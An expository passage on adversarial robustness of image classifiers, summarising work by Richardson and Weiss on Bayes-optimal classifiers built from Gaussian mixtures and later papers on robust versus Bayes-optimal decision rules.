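Richardson and Weiss (2020), in *A Bayes-Optimal View on Adversarial Examples*, created image datasets for which they could compute the Bayes-optimal classifier. They fitted a mixture of Gaussians to each of two groups of photographs, such as smiling and unsmiling faces. Each Gaussian varies along a few directions and has only a little noise in the others. They then drew new images from the two mixtures, so they knew each image's exact density. They made twelve datasets of faces and three of digits. The images are somewhat blurry but realistic, and the optimal classifier labels nearly all of them correctly.

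Whether this classifier is robust depends on how similar the Gaussians' variances are. Suppose all the Gaussians have the same small noise and the same variances along their main directions. Each Gaussian lies around a flat surface, and as the noise shrinks, the classifier assigns each image to the class of the nearest surface. If surfaces of different classes are at least $d$ apart, an attacker has to move almost any image by at least $d/2$ to get it misclassified, regardless of the number of dimensions.

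The classifier is vulnerable if one class hardly varies in some direction and the other varies a lot. In one dimension, for example, two equally common classes centered at 0, with standard deviations of 0.01 and 0.5, have equal densities 0.028 from the center. The classifier is 97.5% accurate, but a change of 0.03 can push any input from the narrow class across the boundary.

To test this on images, Richardson and Weiss added a very broad Gaussian to each class. In the dataset of male and female faces, the average ℓ2 change needed to fool the optimal classifier was 0.9, versus 3.3 in the symmetric version. Changes below 1.5 are almost invisible in these images, and changes of about 3 are obvious. So even a generative classifier with the true densities can be fooled by almost invisible changes.

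All 15 ordinary convolutional networks trained on the symmetric datasets were vulnerable, although the optimal classifier was robust. For smiling faces, the average change needed to alter the classification was 0.86 for the network and 3.14 for the optimal classifier. Training on up to a million images made no significant difference. A support vector machine, an older method that seeks a wide margin between the classes, reached 2.23 on the same data. In these cases the vulnerability comes from the way the networks learn, and exact class densities would remove it. Nobody knows whether the true densities of photographs are closer to the symmetric or the asymmetric case.

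### The best rule under attack

In the one-dimensional example, an input at 0.05 is five standard deviations from the center of the narrow class, so the wide class is the more probable source. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) defines the true label as the more probable class, and concludes that a Bayes-optimal classifier has no adversarial examples if ordinary data can occur anywhere in the input space. Richardson and Weiss count any change in the classifier's answer as a successful attack. Their definition is more useful to a defender, who wants to know what the input was before someone altered it.

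That requires a different rule, even with the same exact densities. If the attacker can move an input by 0.1, the defender can do much better by moving the boundary outward:

| Distance of the boundary from the center | Accuracy without attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.028 (Bayes-optimal) | 97.5% | 40% |
| 0.13 | 90% | 82% |

Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2020), in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, derive the most robust classifiers for problems with two or three Gaussian classes. They show that the densities at an input are enough to determine the best answer for it only when there is no attacker. They also find that the conflict between ordinary and robust accuracy grows when some classes are more common than others.

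The two rules need not differ much. In the examples in *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024), the most robust boundary is often close to the Bayes-optimal one. Several boundaries can also be equally robust but differ in ordinary accuracy, so choosing the most accurate of them can reduce the conflict. But some loss may be unavoidable. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) derives a limit on guaranteed robust accuracy from the overlap between classes, and better density estimation would not raise that limit.

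Exact class densities and a known attack budget are, in principle, enough to determine the most robust classification rule. Finding that rule requires considering every original image that an attacker could have turned into the one received. For photographs, this may be as infeasible as the search in Tramèr's construction.
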